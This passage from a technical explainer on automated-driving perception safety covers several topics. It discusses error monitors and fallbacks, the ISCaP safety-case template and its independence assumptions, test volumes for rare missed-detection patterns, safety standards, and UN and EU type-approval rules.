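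| Flagged frames before the fallback | 5% of correct frames flagged | 64.2% of correct frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 3 | 14 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| 5 | 94 hours | 2.3 seconds |
| 10 | 34,000 years | 23 seconds |

The second column uses the assumed monitor, and the third uses the rate in *TRIM* at a 90 percent catch rate. False alarms probably also cluster, so the long intervals in the second column are far too optimistic.

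Discarded frames also count against the braking car's error budget. The car can tolerate 18 missed frames in any 150, and the assumed monitor discards 14 in 150 on average. Even if the flags were independent, about one window in ten would exceed the limit. But discarded frames are flagged, so the planner doesn't have to treat them as an empty road. If the car holds its speed on those frames instead of accelerating, it can tolerate 28 missed frames in any 150, and far fewer than one window in a thousand would exceed that.

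Holding the last braking command would be better still. In the example, the car brakes at a constant 1 m/s², so the same command would bring it to a stop 5 metres behind the stopped car. But this works only if the detector has found the stopped car before the error begins. Otherwise the last command is to keep driving, and a flag that doesn't include the object's position won't make the planner brake in time.

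### How long the fallback has to last

A detector error can last longer than any delay the designer planned for, so the fallback has to be safe even if no correct frame arrives. Suppose the car brakes to a stop at 3 m/s² after five flagged frames. At 15 m/s, it travels 7.5 metres during those frames and another 37.5 metres while braking. At 30 m/s, the total is 165 metres. The last frames before the first flag must have shown that this stretch of road was clear. If they contained a silent error, the car may brake too late. Other road users may also enter the stretch while the car is braking.

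Stopping is not always safe, since a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. Driving on slowly avoids this but requires some perception that still works, and in fog it might have to work for the rest of the drive. Handing over to a person takes time, and the person may be distracted, as the safety driver was in Tempe.

The vehicle also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. If it returns after the first unflagged frame, a single error that the monitor misses can end the fallback in the middle of a run of errors. Requiring ten unflagged frames in a row makes this very unlikely if the monitor catches each error independently with a probability of 90 percent. But if the scene changes so that the monitor no longer catches the error while the detector still misses the car, all ten frames may go unflagged, and the vehicle will then accelerate towards the car.

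## Building a safety case for a perception component

A fallback limits the errors that a monitor flags, but silent errors remain, and the safety case has to include evidence that they are rare enough. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in its stated use. Its main claims are about the whole vehicle, while test results cover the detector. *The missing link* quotes two sample claims from an earlier template. One is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 percent confidence, and the other is that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

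The paper proposes its own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), which connects the two levels with a chain of inequalities. Each step is arithmetic, so all the uncertainty is in the numbers at the bottom of the chain, which come from tests, traffic data and analysis of the vehicle's hazards.

### From a crash budget to a single frame

ISCaP starts with an upper limit on the probability that the car crashes because of a perception error, assuming that all other components work as designed. It then breaks this limit down in four steps:

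1. Engineers divide the limit among dangerous situations. For each situation they define a hazardous misperception pattern, which consists of a driving scenario and all the error sequences that could cause a crash in it. The limits for all patterns, plus a remainder for situations that the analysis has overlooked, may not exceed the total.
2. They split the probability of each pattern into three factors: how often the scenario occurs, how often the error sequence occurs in that scenario, and how often the sequence then leads to a crash.
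3. They split the second factor by conditions that affect perception but not the car's motion, such as lighting or the colour of another vehicle.
4. For each condition, they calculate the probability of the error sequence from the probability of an error in a single frame. The formula they use is called the linking expression.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

P(error sequence in the scenario) = Σ wⱼ Fⱼ(pⱼ),

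where wⱼ is the share of scenarios in which condition j holds, pⱼ is the probability of an error in one frame under that condition, and Fⱼ is the linking expression.

The engineers also have to show that no other error sequence can cause a crash in the scenario. For the remainder in step 1, the paper suggests using a US list of scenarios that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6 percent. But human drivers caused those crashes, and an automated vehicle may crash in situations that people handle easily.

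### The left turn

In one of the paper's examples, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. A series of wrong position estimates makes an oncoming car appear slower than it is, and the waiting car turns too early. The paper gives no numbers for this case, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

The oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 14 metres per second, so it will arrive in 4.3 seconds, but the turn takes 5 seconds. At ten frames per second, the car moves 1.4 metres between frames. If the detector places it a further 0.4 metres behind its true position in each frame, it appears to move only 1 metre per frame. The planner then expects it in about 6 seconds and starts the turn. Suppose that five such errors in a row are enough to cause this, and that the errors occur in 5 percent of frames both in rain and with oncoming cars that reflect laser light poorly.

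*The missing link* treats errors caused by rain as independent, presumably because the drops are in different places in each frame. But a poorly reflecting surface causes the same problem in every frame. In the extreme case, 5 percent of cars with such surfaces cause the error in every frame and the rest never do.

| Condition | Share of left turns | Frames with an error | Linking expression | Probability of five errors in a row | Contribution to the total |
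|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 10% | 5% | p⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| badly reflecting car | 2% | 5% | p | 5% | 10⁻³ |

The total is about 1 in 1,000 left turns, and almost all of it comes from the rarer condition. An engineer who used p⁵ for both conditions would calculate about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Testing on separate images would not reveal the mistake, because the error rate per frame is the same in both rows.

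The dangerous error is a drift from one frame to the next, as in the earlier example of an oncoming car, but ISCaP's metrics score each frame separately.

### The stopped car, with measured error rates

In the paper's main case study, a car that uses the LiDAR detector PointPillars and has a top speed of 40 kilometres per hour approaches a stopped car. The car normally brakes at 2.01 m/s² and can brake at up to 2.86 m/s². In a physics-based analysis and simulations, the shortest dangerous interruption in braking lasted 0.48 seconds, or 5 frames. The formula reconstructed earlier for the braking car gives the same duration, but it puts the most dangerous moment 15 metres from the stopped car rather than the paper's 19.65 metres.

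The tracker drops an object after 9 consecutive misses, so the paper adds 9 to 5 and defines the hazardous pattern as at least 14 misses, consecutive or not. An approach takes at most 55 frames, so the window bound is at most 13 misses in any 55 consecutive frames, compared with 18 in 150 for the braking car.

The extra 9 frames are available only if the tracker already has a track for the stopped car. If the detector misses the stopped car from the first frame of the approach, the automated vehicle keeps driving at 11.11 metres per second. After about 13 metres, or 1.18 seconds, even maximum braking is too late. Twelve misses at the start are therefore enough for a collision, and the paper's pattern does not include them.

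For the linking expression, the paper assumes that misses are independent:

F(p) = Σ C(55, l) pˡ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, for l = 14 to 55

Here C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose l frames out of 55. The error rates come from KITTI frames with a car ahead, which the paper divides into uncrowded scenes and crowded ones, with more than 10 objects within 40 metres:

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
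| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames with a miss | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Share of scenes, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of it, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them, because their miss rate is estimated from only 67 frames and is therefore very uncertain. The paper's normal approximation understates this uncertainty, since the 67 frames contain too few misses (three) for it to be accurate. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence level gives an upper limit on the miss rate of about 15 percent instead of 11. The probability of at least 14 misses in a crowded scene then rises to 3.7 percent,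 and the total to about 1 in 600.

#### Without the independence assumption

The single-frame miss rate limits the share of approaches with at least 14 misses, however the frames depend on each other. At a miss rate of 6.7 percent, the detector misses the car in 3.7 of 55 frames on average. If a share q of approaches has at least 14 misses, the average is at least 14q, so q can be at most 3.7/14, or 26 percent. The single-frame miss rate alone is compatible with any share from zero to 26 percent. Assuming that the frames are independent narrows this to 0.001 percent.

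The paper acknowledges that the assumption holds only for typical cars. If one stopped car in 1,000 is a car the detector never recognises, the probability of the pattern is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the paper's total. The paper proposes separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars, but an engineer would first have to know which cars are unusual for the detector and how common they are.

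The same assumption appears in simpler reliability estimates. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues start with a pedestrian detector that scores 90.2 percent and accept a detection if it appears in at least two of three frames. If the frames are independent, this raises the score to 97.3 percent. If the three frames always give the same result, as they might for a pedestrian in dark clothing, the score stays at 90.2 percent.

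#### Compared with a human driver

The case study assumes a junction every 500 metres with a stopped car at each one, so a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres per hour makes 80 approaches per hour. It also treats every pattern of 14 or more misses as a crash. Under these assumptions, the published total gives an upper limit of one crash in about 125 hours. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), matching the average driver in Germany requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, or one in 100,000 hours. The upper limit is about 800 times that target. The true crash rate may be much lower, but the argument does not prove that it is.

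### How much testing a rare pattern requires

Engineers can avoid the linking expression by testing whole approaches and counting each as one trial, in which the hazardous pattern either occurs or does not. They then don't need to know how strongly the frames within an approach depend on each other.

If the pattern has a probability q per approach, the chance of not seeing it in n independent approaches is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of q for which this chance is only 5 percent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is

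q ≈ 3/n.

The table shows what this means for the case study's car:

| Upper limit to be shown | Approaches without the pattern | Distance | Driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 km | 375 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1.5 million km | 37,500 hours |
| 1 in 8 million | 24 million | 12 million km | 300,000 hours |

The last row corresponds to 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour if missed stopped cars use up the entire accident budget. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day would need a little over a year to make the required number of approaches. If the pattern occurs even once, that number rises by more than half.

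In the first row, 30,000 approaches give roughly the limit that ISCaP calculated from 1,546 separate frames. ISCaP replaces almost all of this testing with the independence assumption.

Counting frames as trials would greatly understate the testing needed. At 55 frames per approach, three million frames come from only about 54,500 approaches, which support a limit of about 1 in 18,000, rather than the 1 in a million that three million independent trials would support. Approaches can also depend on each other. If a test car passes the same parked van every morning, a hundred approaches to that van provide little evidence about other vehicles.

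Popov and colleagues consider it impractical to show such low accident rates before mass deployment by test driving alone. They argue that manufacturers need confidence beforehand, from a method that engineers can verify mathematically or validate with less new data. Their model divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. In each state that requires braking, the car may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or miss it.

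Unlike a single-frame error rate, this model accounts for how long perception failures last. With the published settings, an overlooked hazard leads to late detection or an accident after an average of 0.8 seconds when the car is driving fast between intersections, and 2.9 seconds when it is driving slowly at one. But the model needs many such parameters, and some are based on little data. For example, the rate at which fast cars at an intersection start braking comes from two observations.

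### Splitting the tests by driving condition

ISCaP treats weather, lighting and similar conditions separately, but this does not reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a manufacturer records 3 million approaches without a hazardous pattern, spread evenly over ten conditions. Each condition has 300,000 approaches, which gives a limit of 1 in 100,000. The weighted average of the ten limits is also 1 in 100,000, ten times higher than the limit of 1 in 1 million for all approaches together.

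Separate limits let an engineer recalculate the total probability when conditions change, without retesting the detector. In the case study, the upper limit on the share of crowded scenes is 4.3 percent. In a city where that limit is 20 percent, the total probability would be about four times as high. The shares can come from weather records or vehicle sales figures. A manufacturer can also collect extra data in the worst conditions, or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain.

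The calculation cannot account for a condition that nobody has listed. KITTI shows a small German city by day, in summer and in clear weather, so the case study has no error rate for snow. New types of vehicle also appear on the road after testing ends, and the old error rates may not apply to them.

Simulation can produce millions of approaches, but it suits some of ISCaP's factors better than others. An engineer can find out how often 14 misses lead to a crash by inserting them into simulated drives, where the result depends mainly on brakes, speeds and planning software. Simulation can show how often the detector produces 14 misses only if the simulated sensor data causes detector errors as often, and for as long, as real data would. Engineers can check this only by comparing the simulation with real drives.

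#### After retraining

Manufacturers retrain detectors frequently, and the new network may make different errors. *The missing link* presents the ease of updating a safety case after retraining as a strength of ISCaP, because the argument and the test data stay the same and only the single-frame error rates need updating. This is true only if the linking expression still applies. How long errors persist depends partly on the network, so a retrained detector could have a lower miss rate but longer error runs.

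Engineers can replay recorded approaches through the new network instead of driving them again. But if they trained the new network on the old one's failures in these recordings, it will probably do better on the recordings than on the road, so the recordings no longer provide independent evidence.

### What the safety standards ask for

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compare how existing standards treat neural networks. Four of them matter most for a perception component:

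- ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it, and derive a required integrity level.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, and manufacturers have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
- ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. It addresses weaknesses such as poor generalisation and recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness testing.
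- UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, requires rigorous justification of safety claims. It explicitly names problems of neural networks, including their vulnerability to manipulated inputs.

According to Pavlitska and colleagues, neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. They compare standards on five weaknesses: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. In their assessment, UL 4600 covers all five and ISO 26262 covers none. None of the five concerns how errors follow one another over time, so a standard could cover them all and still not limit runs of errors.

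When engineers rate a hazard under ISO 26262, they can measure exposure by how often a traffic situation occurs or how long it lasts, but these measures don't cover the detector's errors. ISO 21448 has no concept for a series of errors, so the analysis of the braking car had to add one. A manufacturer could still use a window bound to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, or to justify a safety claim under UL 4600.

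### UN and EU type approval

Under type approval, an authority checks a vehicle's design before the manufacturer may sell the vehicle. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving and a corresponding UN Regulation on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they were expected to enter into force about a month later.

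Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also have an audited safety management system, prove that their simulation tools are credible, and monitor and report how the vehicles perform after sale. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance metric.

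The global regulation does not take effect automatically in each country. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each signatory starts its own process to adopt all or part of it, and gives written notice if it cannot. China is preparing a national regulation with more detailed provisions. The UN is also writing guidance on the evidence manufacturers should provide, with a revised draft due in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

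*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area or along a fixed route, and for automated parking. Its definition of operational safety lists false and missed detections as a source of hazards, along with fog, rain and low sun. The definition requires the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning the overall risk must be no higher than with a human driver in comparable situations. It sets no limit on how many detections a system may miss, or how many in a row.

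Neither the UN News summary nor NHTSA's outline mentions limits on error sequences. Summaries can omit technical details, but a fixed limit would fit poorly with rules that let manufacturers choose their safety argument. Those rules also let a manufacturer propose its own limit. For example, the EU's application form has an entry for acceptance criteria, where a manufacturer could state a window bound and explain why it is sufficient.

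Published safety cases don't necessarily go into this much detail. Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries, published a framework for its safety case in 2021. According to *The missing link*, the framework's claims are general and don't cover individual components. One of the most detailed is that "the systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design". ISCaP's stopped-car example and the SMIRK pedestrian system have explicit limits on missed frames, but both are research work, tested on recorded or simulated data.

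### Proved and statistical bounds as evidence

A proved bound rules out every sequence that violates it, as long as its assumptions hold. A statistical bound permits violations but limits their probability. For the case study's car, a statistical bound might be that, with 95 percent confidence, the probability of more than 13 misses in an approach is at most 1 in a million. The 95 percent describes how reliable the test method is, and the 1 in a million describes the detector.

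At 80 approaches per hour, a car makes 400,000 approaches in 5,000 hours of driving. If the probability of exceeding the limit is exactly one in a million per approach, there is a 33 percent chance that the car exceeds it at least once in that time. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven for 5,000 hours, would exceed the limit about 400 times, though not every case would lead to a crash.

An assessor can check a proved bound step by step. The bound covers rare sequences that no test drive has produced, and it doesn't depend on how often each driving condition occurs. If an assumption changes, such as the maximum braking rate, an engineer can recalculate the result. But for a learned detector, the proof covers only the part of the argument about the vehicle, so calling the whole result a proof would mislead the assessor.

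A statistical bound comes from testing the actual network, so it includes errors that nobody can explain. It also suits the approval rules, which are based on whether the overall risk is higher than with a human driver and do not require zero dangerous errors. However, the bound applies only to driving that resembles the test.

The stronger option for certification is to combine a proof about the vehicle with a test on whole approaches. Engineers use the proof to identify which error patterns to look for, so they don't have to wait for actual crashes. They then use the test to put an upper bound on how often those patterns occur. A demanding target still requires millions of approaches, and the proof has to cover cases such as the 12 misses at the start of an approach, or the test will count the wrong events.

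As with a perception contract, a single recorded violation shows that a proved bound is false but only weakens a statistical one. If one hazardous pattern occurs in 3 million approaches, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate rises from 1.0 to about 1.6 per million approaches, and the authority has to decide whether that is still acceptable.
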